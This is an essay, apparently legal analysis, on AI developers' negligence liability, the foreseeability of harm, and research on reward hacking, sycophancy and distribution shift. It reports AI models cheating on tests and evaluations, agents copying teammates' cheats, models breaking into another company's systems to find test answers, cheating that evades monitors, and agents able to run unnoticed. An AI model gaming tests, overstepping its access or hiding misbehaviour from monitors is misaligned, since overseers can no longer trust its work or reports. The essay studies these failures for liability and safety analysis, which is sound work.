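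Despite the label, much of the bill is about fault. A developer would be liable for a design if it failed to use reasonable care, and a plaintiff alleging an unreasonably dangerous design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. An Illinois bill, SB 3502, goes further and would make lack of reasonable care a condition of any product liability claim against a developer.

Other federal proposals differ in how much fault they require. A draft described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* would allow negligence, strict-liability and warranty claims against developers, but would override state AI regulations. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* on September talks about a duty of care aimed at catastrophic risks. A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would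 protect developers whose tools professionals use, except for recklessness or wilful misconduct, according to NBC News.

At a Senate hearing on September 30, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley, who chaired the hearing, had announced a bill that would instead make developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so the bill would help victims only if it added to their existing claims. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported the next day that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced legislation on civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents.

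A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. She plans to pursue liability legislation after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). But any such bill is unlikely to become law while President Trump is in office. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

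## How specifically a harm must be foreseen

None of these bills has become law, so the heart patient's family would still have to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm. Whether they succeed would depend a lot on how the court describes the harm. The family's lawyer would accurately call it a dangerous scheduling mistake, while the developer's lawyer would, just as accurately, call it an obscure interaction with this hospital's data.

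People who infer fault from a well-documented failure usually describe the harm more broadly than people who infer nothing from it. Abungu wants courts to describe it very broadly when they decide whether there was a duty, while the judge in *Walters* described it narrowly when she considered actual malice.

*Foreseeability Conventions* (Witt and Savige, 2023) describes more than a century of complaints about the problem of deciding how specifically a harm must be foreseeable. In 1952 the torts scholar Clarence Morris wrote that any jury would find some ordinary accidents foreseeable and some freakish ones unforeseeable. For the many accidents in between, he thought that the result depended on whether the court described the facts generally or in detail, and that no authority told judges which to do.

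*Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928) is the standard example. Railway staff helped a passenger carrying a package wrapped in newspaper onto a moving train, and fireworks in the package exploded and injured a woman many feet away. Hardly anyone could have foreseen that sequence, but it was easy to foresee that careless railway staff might hurt somebody on a platform. As Witt and Savige tell it, Judge Cardozo described the harm in detail and ruled for the railway, while Judge Andrews described it generally and dissented.

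### The kind of harm and the route to it

The courts' partial answer is that the defendant must have been able to foresee the kind of harm that happened, but need not have been able to foresee exactly how it came about.

*United Novelty v. Daniels* (Mississippi, 1949) is an extreme case. According to Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire*, Daniels was cleaning a machine with gasoline, and some dripped onto a rat inside. The rat ran towards the open flame of a gas heater, and the explosion killed Daniels. The state's supreme court upheld a verdict for his family. No employer could have predicted the rat, but it was enough that anyone could predict that gasoline might catch fire near an open flame.

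Two British cases from 1963 are harder to reconcile. In the House of Lords case *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, Post Office workmen took a tea break and left an open manhole under a tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp down the hole. After they climbed out, the younger boy tripped over the lamp and knocked it back in. Paraffin escaped, vaporised and exploded, and the boy fell into the hole and was severely burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected the explosion.

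The Scottish courts had ruled against the boy for that reason, but the House of Lords reversed them. A child who plays with a paraffin lamp may well burn himself, and Lord Guest thought an explosion was just one way for that to happen. Lord Jenkins pointed out that under the lower courts' approach, a boy would win his case if he set his clothes alight with the lamp but lose if it exploded in his face.

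Nine months later, the Court of Appeal ruled against the plaintiff in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). Doughty's employer heated metal parts in a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Celsius. A workman accidentally knocked the bath's asbestos-cement cover into the liquid, and two men moved closer to see where it had gone. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who had come to deliver a message. Factories had used such covers for more than twenty years. Only experiments after the accident revealed that, at that temperature, the material gave off water, which turned to steam and threw the liquid out.

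Doughty's lawyer relied on *Hughes*. He argued that everyone knew an object falling into the bath might splash someone, and that the eruption was just a more dramatic way for the same liquid to burn the same sort of victim. Lord Pearce, who had also sat in *Hughes*, called this "quite unrealistic". The lamp in *Hughes* was a known danger that behaved unexpectedly, whereas nobody in *Doughty* knew that the cover was dangerous at all. The known danger was a splash, which would have travelled only about a foot, and no splash touched Doughty.

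Lord Pearce and Lord Justice Diplock also found that the employer had not been careless towards Doughty. Given what people knew at the time, the company could have put the cover into the bath on purpose without being negligent, so the judges did not see how knocking it in by accident could be negligent.

A test that the American judge Henry Friendly used in 1964 fits both results fairly well. A badly moored ship had broken loose on the Buffalo River and hit another ship. The two then jammed against a drawbridge and dammed the river, which flooded property for miles. Friendly saw no reason to excuse a careless defendant from a larger, unlikely loss if it was broadly the same sort of damage as the likely loss, came from the same forces and fell on the same class of people. The boy's injuries in *Hughes* meet all three conditions. Doughty's burns were the same sort of damage that a splash would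 have caused, but they came from steam below the surface rather than a falling object, and the steam reached people whom a splash would have missed.

Friendly's test still leaves some choice in how to describe the expected damage. Witt and Savige point out that the flood in Buffalo was the same kind of damage if what was expected was "property damage", but a different kind if it was "collision damage".

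### The American rule on scope of liability

The Third Restatement gives American courts a similar rule called "scope of liability", a term that replaces "proximate cause". Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), the Supreme Court of Iowa repeated the Restatement's illustration, in which a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter is not liable for the broken toe, because his conduct was careless only in creating the risk that the child would shoot someone.

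In *Thompson*, a couple took apart a trampoline and left the pieces unsecured about 38 feet from a gravel road. A few weeks later, a storm blew the top onto the road, and a pastor swerved to avoid it and rolled his car. The lower courts thought this was unforeseeable and dismissed his claim, but the Supreme Court of Iowa sent it to trial. The court explained that a judge considering the scope of liability before trial should first list all the harms whose risk could lead a jury to find the conduct careless, and then ask whether a reasonable jury could include the plaintiff's harm among them.

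This is an improvement, because lawyers must say what was careless before they argue about how far liability extends. But Witt and Savige object that people can describe risks as broadly or narrowly as they can describe accidents. If the hunter's carelessness was creating a risk that the gun would hurt the child, the broken toe falls within that risk after all.

### Three failures at three levels

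The hypothetical navigation app, driverless taxi and skin-cancer app are examples of the three failure modes. Lawyers could describe each failure in at least three ways:

| Failure | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misspecification: the navigation app | The app may send drivers somewhere dangerous | The app may send drivers into an evacuated area, because it treats empty roads as good ones | When a truck blocks this freeway, the app will send these cars down this street, where a fire will trap them |
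| Weak robustness: the driverless taxi | The taxi may cause a crash | The taxi may brake hard for a picture of a face | The taxi will brake beside a bus that carries Bruce Springsteen's face |
| Unrepresentative data: the skin-cancer app | The app may misjudge some users' skin | The app may miss cancer on dark skin, because few of its training images show any | The app will miss the melanoma in this patient's photograph |
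| Stage at which a court would probably use it | Duty, where foreseeability matters there | Breach, and usually scope of liability | None |

Judges who consider foreseeability at the duty stage are usually deciding whether a whole class of defendants must take care, so a broad description of the harm is enough. Some courts, such as New York's, might require a description closer to those in the middle column. Judges in states that follow the Third Restatement don't need a description at this stage.

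To decide breach, the jury must decide what the developer should have done differently, so the danger has to be described in more detail. For scope of liability, a court would probably keep the middle description of the danger but let the details vary. If the taxi braked for a cartoon face instead of a photograph, and a cyclist rather than a car hit it from behind, the injury would still come from a collision caused by needless braking.

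Claimants should not have to prove that the harm, narrowly described, was foreseeable. That requirement would defeat nearly every claim, including the boy's in *Hughes*, and would most help developers whose systems are hardest to predict.

### Descriptions a developer can act on

The middle descriptions are the most defensible because a developer can use them to choose a useful precaution. An engineer who hears only that the taxi may cause a crash can do little except perhaps keep it off the road. If she hears that it may brake for a picture of a face, she can test it near posters or make it check with a second sensor that the face has a body. With the narrow description, she could train the taxi to ignore pictures of Bruce Springsteen, but it would still brake for pictures of other singers.

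According to *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024), courts decide breach by asking whether a reasonable person would have taken a precaution that the defendant neglected and that would have prevented the harm. The description of the harm should therefore cover the accidents that the precaution would guard against.

How specifically a harm is described can change the result of Hand's inequality. Suppose that 5,000 different pictures of faces might appear beside taxis next year, and that each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $20 million of collisions. A test with posters would cost $200,000 and reveal the problem with all of them. The expected loss from Springsteen's picture alone is $2,000, which makes the test look like a waste of money, but the expected loss from all 5,000 pictures is $10 million. A defence lawyer gets the smaller figure by ignoring the other 4,999 pictures,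 which the same test would have dealt with. A plaintiff's lawyer can inflate the expected loss by counting every crash that a taxi might have, although the test would prevent only those that pictures cause.

The philosopher Michael Moore is one of the harshest critics of foreseeability as a limit on liability, but he thinks it still works for deciding breach, because Hand's inequality includes every possible harm and discounts each by its probability. Witt and Savige reply that he is too optimistic, because somebody must still decide which harms a reasonable person would have included. They are right. In *Doughty*, for example, nobody in the factory would have included an eruption. But that argument is about what people knew at the time, which witnesses and documents can help settle, so it is a better argument to have than one about wording.

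Lawyers who use chatbots face the same issue. In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) call fabricated legal citations a "foreseeable engineering risk". They model how a chatbot's attention mechanism weighs earlier words to choose the next one, and calculate the step at which the output changes from sound legal analysis to an invented case. In their example, this happens after six correct pieces of analysis in a row, by which time a lawyer may have stopped checking.

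Their model is deliberately simple, with a single attention unit where real systems have many, so a lawyer cannot use it to predict when a commercial chatbot will invent something. But the lawyer needs to know only that chatbots invent cases, because the precaution is to look up every citation.

The precaution test has two weaknesses. First, a plaintiff can choose the precaution after the accident and tailor it to what happened, for example by arguing that the developer should have tested the system on singers' faces on moving buses. The court therefore has to ask whether the developer had reason to run that test before anyone was hurt, which depends on what people knew about the failure mode. Second, the precaution test cannot determine the scope of liability by itself. Bolting the cover to the bath would have prevented the eruption as well as any splash, and the child's toe would not have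 been injured if the hunter had kept hold of his gun. The court still has to ask whether the risk of that harm was one of the reasons to take the precaution.

### What courts have not settled

Judges disagree about ordinary accidents even when the rules are good. In the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Curtis Gene Hoyt v. Gutterz Bowl & Lounge L.L.C* (2013), a customer named Hoyt taunted another, Knapp, until the bar's owner told Hoyt to leave. Someone then knocked Hoyt unconscious in the parking lot, and Knapp admitted to the police that he had hit him. The bar said it could not have foreseen that a man who had shown no physical aggression would attack the person provoking him. Hoyt described the risk as a quarrel between drinkers that turned into a fight.

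The majority held that a jury could find for Hoyt on either description. It cited the Third Restatement's acknowledgment, in a comment, that no simple rule determines how general the description should be. If two plausible descriptions lead to different results and any line between them would be arbitrary, the jury should decide. Three justices dissented because they thought the bar had plainly acted reasonably.

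AI developers have even less case law to guide them. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little or none on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose models, and could not say how courts would decide which injuries were unforeseeable. They also warned that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because it seems unfair to make the defendant pay. In one of their examples, a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts, which they thought was "at least arguably" foreseeable to the developer. The OpenAI break-ins of July 2026 would make it harder to argue that such hacking was unforeseeable. Similarly, an employer who dropped an asbestos cover into a bath after the experiments could no longer have used Doughty's case as a defence.

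Witt and Savige think courts handle foreseeability mainly through conventions they have developed for recurring situations. In injury cases, for instance, courts usually describe the harm in general terms, while in contract cases they ask whether the parties had the specific loss in mind. A hospital that sued the agent's developer for lost income under their contract might therefore face a stricter test than the patient's family. Courts have not had enough AI cases to develop conventions for them.

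Suppose the agent wrongly postpones a heart operation, and the patient dies of an infection he catches on the ward while he waits. His family should win if the developer was careless because patients may come to harm when they wait too long, but not if it was careless because his heart might fail. Friendly's test doesn't settle the case, since the victim is the expected one but the infection is a different force. It would help to ask a cardiologist why heart patients should not be kept waiting in hospital. If she mentioned infections before anyone told her how this patient died, the family would have a good argument that his death was within the risk.

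## What developers know and can test about misspecified goals

When a misspecified goal causes harm, a plaintiff can usually show that the developer had reason to test for the problem before anyone was hurt. Researchers have warned for years that a system trained to increase a proxy measure may harm whatever the proxy stands for, and some have proved that almost every proxy carries this risk. Predicting what a particular system will do is much harder.

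### How a useful proxy becomes harmful

Suppose the hospital wants its scheduling agent to help patients, and the developer rewards the agent for shortening the average wait. At first the agent fills the gaps between operations, and everyone waits less. Once the gaps are full, it can shorten the average only by changing the order. One operating room has a six-hour heart operation and six one-hour operations. If the heart patient goes first, the others wait between 6 and 11 hours, and the average wait is about 7.3 hours. If he goes last, the average falls to 3 hours. The agent therefore puts him last, and it will keep doing so as long as shorter cases arrive.

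*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the same pattern in earlier experiments. The true reward rises with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapses as the proxy keeps rising. The researchers set out to find when a proxy is safe from this collapse.

A policy, in their terms, is a rule for choosing actions. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under the true reward function, and J₂(π) the total it can expect under the proxy. The pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

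J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, the proxy favours π although π′ is really better. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It is not safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and no other room then earns 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing on the proxy but is worth 1.

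The main theorem generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the probabilities of some policy can be nudged in every direction without leaving the set. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither is trivial (giving every policy the same score), then they are equivalent, meaning that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) exactly when J₂(π) < J₂(π′). Trivial cases aside, a proxy is therefore unhackable on such a set only if it ranks every policy in it as the true goal does.

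The proof is short if a policy may choose between two others at random at the start and then follow the one chosen. If the true reward and the proxy never rank two policies in opposite orders, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Any other policy π has the same true reward as a mixture that plays the best policy with some probability α and the worst one otherwise, and the same proxy reward as a mixture with some probability β. If α were 0.7 and β were 0.5, a mixture with probability 0.6 would have a lower true reward than π but a higher proxy reward, which contradicts the assumption. Hence α must equal β for every policy, and the two rankings are identical. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that have no memory, and show that it holds even among policies that are already close to the best.

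If the system can choose from only a finite number of policies, a safe proxy that differs from the true goal nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected statement of the condition. This result helps little with a language model, which picks each word according to adjustable probabilities and so has infinitely many possible policies.

A developer that trains on a proxy therefore has to expect that its system could score higher on the proxy while doing worse at the intended task. But a plaintiff cannot win with the theorem alone, because it applies to careful developers too. Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. Their definition counts disagreements of any size between the proxy and the true goal, including ones that no training run would reach. They admit, for example, that an agent learning to wash dishes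 is very unlikely to solve climate change.

Developers also can't use the theorem to predict which exploit a model will find. In April 2026 OpenAI explained why several versions of ChatGPT had become fixated on goblins and gremlins. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the company had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and that it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned mischievous creatures. It was predictable that rewarding nerdiness would have side effects, but hardly anyone would have predicted this particular one.

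A later definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), may be more useful to a court. Under it, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A developer can check for this without predicting how the policy will exploit the proxy. The maker of the scheduling agent could compare deaths and complications, rather than average waits, under the agent's schedules and the ones nurses drew up before.

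### What tests of AI models have found

The best-known early case is a boat in the video game CoastRunners. In 2016, OpenAI researchers rewarded a program for its score, and the boat circled, collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race. By 2020, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind had compiled a long list of such cases. In one, a robot hand hovered between the camera and a ball so that it would seem to be grasping the ball.

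Those systems could not have identified what their designers wanted, but newer ones often can, according to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on one set of software tasks but more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because it could see the whole scoring program there. On one research task, it cheated at some point in every run. After o3 planned one of these shortcuts, METR asked it ten times whether the plan respected the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

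It is often hard to tell cheating from a clever solution, so Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed *ImpossibleBench*, a set of tasks that models could pass only by cheating. They took existing programming problems and changed the tests to contradict the instructions, which they told the models to follow. If the instructions imply that a function should return 4, for example, the altered test might require 5. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of one set of tasks based on real software projects, but only 2.9 per cent of a set based on short, self-contained problems.

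Current models still cheat, though at very different rates. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents difficult assignments along with a planted clue to an illegitimate shortcut. One assignment was to work out where a photograph was taken, with the coordinates in a nearby file. Average cheating rates across ten kinds of task ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7. In one run, the older Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step.

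Developers contribute to specification gaming when they choose to train models to reason with reinforcement learning. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models, each with one model from before this training and one from after it. In every pair, the later model gamed its task more often, by between 32 and 170 per cent. Most of the test settings did not involve programming. In one, a customer-service agent had to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers measured whether it left the link out more often for angry customers.

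Developers seem able to reduce a particular kind of cheating once someone has measured it. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, examined how models had passed tasks in a well-known software benchmark. It confirmed cheating on 24 per cent of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 passed, 73 per cent of those that Claude Fable 5 passed, and 11 per cent of those that Fable 5.1 passed. Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 68 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. The test conditions varied, so these figures do not prove that better training caused the declines.

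The improvement may also be narrow. Much of the cheating that Luo and colleagues found was looking up the official fix in a project's history. GPT-6 Astra also avoided this shortcut when Phan and colleagues tested for it, but it cheated in 90 per cent of their mathematical research tasks and in all of their tedious calculations. A developer that tests only for a kind of cheating it has already fixed will get a reassuring result that its customers should not rely on, much as the skin-cancer app did very well on northern Europeans.

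### Agents that copy one another

Most of these tests involve one agent at a time, although firms increasingly use agents in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test and instructions that forbade cheating to pass it. Among agents based on one OpenAI model, 7 per cent cheated when working alone, compared with 94 per cent after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

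Agents often copied a cheat even after it had been caught. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats. The record nearly always marked the cheat as rejected, but it still showed agents how to cheat, and 59 of the 172 who saw one went on to cheat themselves.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the 94 per cent figure can't be assumed to hold in a setting such as a hospital. In large networks of agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Models also differed. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test.

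Before November 2026, a firm that tested its agents only one by one could have said it had little reason to expect such a jump. A firm that now sells teams of agents would find that harder to argue, particularly since the test is simple. The firm can put a bad example in the shared record and see what the other agents do.

### Which precautions work

Researchers have tried several precautions that cost very little:

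| Precaution | Model and source | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Adding "Please do not cheat" | o3 (METR) | 80% | 80% |
| Telling the model to stop and report faulty tests | GPT-5 (Zhong and colleagues) | 92% | 1% |
| Letting the model hand the task to a human | GPT-5 (Zhong and colleagues) | 54% | 9% |
| Posting one warning in the team's chat | An OpenAI model (Vaid) | 61 of 80 agents | 12 agents |

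The request not to cheat may have failed because o3 could already identify its behaviour as cheating. The measures that worked gave the model something else to do or told it exactly what was wrong. This explanation is only a guess, because the tasks and models also differed. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that a prompt about producing valid results lowered cheating by only about 6 percentage points, from a rate above 50 per cent. Phan and colleagues found that reminders often helped considerably, but one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more after a reminder to do its own work.

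A developer cannot assume that a precaution described in a paper will work on its own model. The option to hand over to a human helped GPT-5 a lot but made far less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. But testing a few instructions on one's own model takes little effort, and a developer that never tried any would have trouble defending that omission under Hand's inequality.

Stronger measures have greater drawbacks. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models did worse on versions of the tasks that could be solved without cheating. Automated monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the larger projects, where a customer would need them most.

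METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Rogero reports better results from "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the task is allowed, so that it does not learn to disobey instructions. Nobody fully understands why this works, and it has gaps. A developer whose model cheats despite serious efforts to prevent it has therefore not necessarily been careless. The evidence of negligence would be stronger if the developer had trained the model until the monitor stopped detecting cheating and never checked whether the cheating had stopped.

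### Whether the July 2026 break-in was foreseeable

OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, apparently to find the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI said on July 21 that its unreleased models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

If someone had sued OpenAI over a similar break-in in mid-2025, the company could have quoted METR in its defence. METR thought then that the cheating it had seen was "relatively benign", and that situations in which it would do serious harm were "rather contrived". That defence was much weaker a year later, given the evidence Rogero lists. In March 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which test it was taking and looked for the answers online, succeeding twice and failing sixteen times. In late June, METR reported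 that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model it had evaluated.

METR had also studied the internal agents of four AI companies, including OpenAI, in the spring. It concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without anyone's knowledge, at least on a small scale (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

By July, then, OpenAI could foresee that a model might go outside a test to find the answers, even if it could not foresee the target. OpenAI's best argument would be that the models in these reports had mostly looked for answers, while its own models attacked another company. That argument would probably fail because OpenAI was testing, with reduced safeguards, how well its models could attack computer systems, and had seen warning signs of its own.

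### Cost as a stand-in for illness

A bad proxy can cause harm even when the system does nothing like cheating. American health systems use prediction algorithms to decide which patients should get extra help with complex conditions. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm that affected millions of people. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and health systems treated that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

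Cost seems a reasonable proxy for illness, since sick people generally cost more. But less money is spent on Black patients because they have less access to care, so equally sick Black patients were predicted to cost less and received lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The proxy failed without the system finding any strange strategy, and predicting cost more accurately would not have solved the problem.

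A developer could have found the bias by checking whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill, which is essentially what Obermeyer and colleagues did. They measured illness by signs that it was uncontrolled, so the test needed no new theory and no access to the algorithm's internals. Anyone who knew that Black Americans have less access to care had a reason to run it.

The developer could reply that other developers did the same, since the researchers call the algorithm typical of the industry. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, that would not be a complete defence. As with the skin-cancer app, a patient would have more difficulty proving causation. She would have to show that a better score would have got her into the programme and that the extra help would probably have prevented her injury.

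### The sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much too eager to please. It flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's frank post-mortem, explains that the company had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

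Most of this was known before the update. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues had shown that training on human preferences can favour agreement over truth. OpenAI's own guidelines prohibited sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". But its pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because its other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it.

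That last check was weak because it had the same flaw as the reward. OpenAI trained the model partly on users' approval and then took their approval as evidence that the training had worked. A better test was available. Phan and colleagues, for example, measure sycophancy by asking a model to estimate a probability with and without the user's opinion in the question and seeing how far the estimate moves. A developer could run thousands of such pairs without involving users.

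This makes a fairly good case for breach. Even if the update had seriously injured only one user in ten million, that would have been 50 people in a week, and the missing test would have taken few resources. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy. The rule about later repairs would probably keep that change out of evidence, but it might not exclude the company's account of what it knew before the launch.

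It is harder to identify who was injured. Bad advice and flattery mostly cause embarrassment, lost money or distress, which negligence law seldom compensates. The update was live for only a few days, and a plaintiff would have to show that the earlier version would have answered her differently.

### Lawsuits over chatbots that aim to please

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia alleged that the maker of Character.AI designed its chatbots to keep children engaged, and that this contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son in February 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product and let most of her claims proceed, including negligence. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the company had been careless. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the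 case.

*Raine v. OpenAI* more closely concerns sycophancy. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide sued OpenAI in a California court for negligence and strict liability. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster emotional dependence, that the model validated their son's most harmful thoughts, and that the company cut safety testing short to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that the boy had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits over GPT-4o followed in California the same month. At the beginning of 2026, no court had decided whether any of these allegations were true.

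The boy died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update could not have contributed to his death. But OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o, which could still help his parents' case. If internal messages show that those discussions began before April 11, the company will struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. His parents would still have to prove that a better-tested model would have answered him differently, and that he would then have lived.

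## What developers know and can test about weak robustness

A developer can choose the right goal and still release a system that fails when conditions change. The maker of the tumour detector trains it to find tumours and counts how many it finds in images held back from training. But when a hospital connects it to a different scanner, it starts to miss them. Developers have known about this problem for at least as long as they have known about bad proxies. They can often test for it more directly than for bad proxies, because many of the changes are easy to list in advance, such as another hospital, night, rain or roadworks.

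### Why a good test score is not enough

Training makes a model's average error small on one particular mix of cases. In symbols, it looks for a model f with a low value of

E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X is an input, Y is the correct answer, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and E_P is the average over cases drawn from the training distribution P. The held-back test images normally come from P as well, so the test score estimates the same average. But customers draw their cases from some other distribution Q, and the score may say little about the average there.

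Suppose a driverless taxi is trained in Phoenix, where 1 per cent of its trips are wet. It makes a serious error on 0.1 per cent of dry trips and 5 per cent of wet ones, or about 0.15 per cent overall. In a city where 40 per cent of trips are wet, the same taxi will make a serious error on about 2.1 per cent of trips, roughly 14 times the Phoenix rate. A developer that recorded errors separately by weather could calculate this increase before deploying the taxi there.

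The rain is an example of covariate shift, in which some inputs become more common but the right answer to each stays the same. In label shift, some answers become more or less common, as when a tumour detector moves from a screening clinic to a cancer ward, where many more patients have tumours. In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. If doctors adopt a new guideline that calls for earlier surgery on certain patients, a scheduling agent trained on old records will keep scheduling their surgery at the old, later times. Real changes often combine all three.

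WILDS, a collection of ten datasets that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, measured how much such changes matter outside the laboratory. In one dataset, models trained to recognise tumour tissue on slides from several hospitals were right about 93 per cent of the time on new slides from those hospitals, but only 70 per cent of the time on slides from a different one. Those models are old and small by today's standards, but the result has been public for five years, so the maker of a medical model would struggle to argue that a drop in accuracy at a new hospital was unforeseeable.

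Chatbots have a version of the same problem, because users' messages differ from test questions. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) tested three language models, including GPT-4o, on medical cases. Given written descriptions of the cases, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. When members of the public played the patients and asked the same models for help, the participants identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than people without a chatbot. They often left out important details. Newer models may ask better questions, but a developer can find out whether they do only by testing them with people.

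### Equal scores, different behaviour

Collecting data that looks more like the conditions of use helps, but may not be enough. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary factors, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights, can determine which of these models the developer gets.

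They trained an image classifier called ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only those random numbers, and did much the same with thirty versions of a larger model called BiT. Then they tested all of them on ordinary photographs and on damaged ones. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, with the standard deviation between versions in brackets:

| Photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---:|---:|
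| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |

The fifty versions of ResNet-50 scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, a lucky version would get about 24 per cent right and an unlucky one about 15 per cent, and the developer could not tell which it had from the score on ordinary photographs. The larger model did much better on average, but its versions still differed far more on damaged photographs than on ordinary ones.

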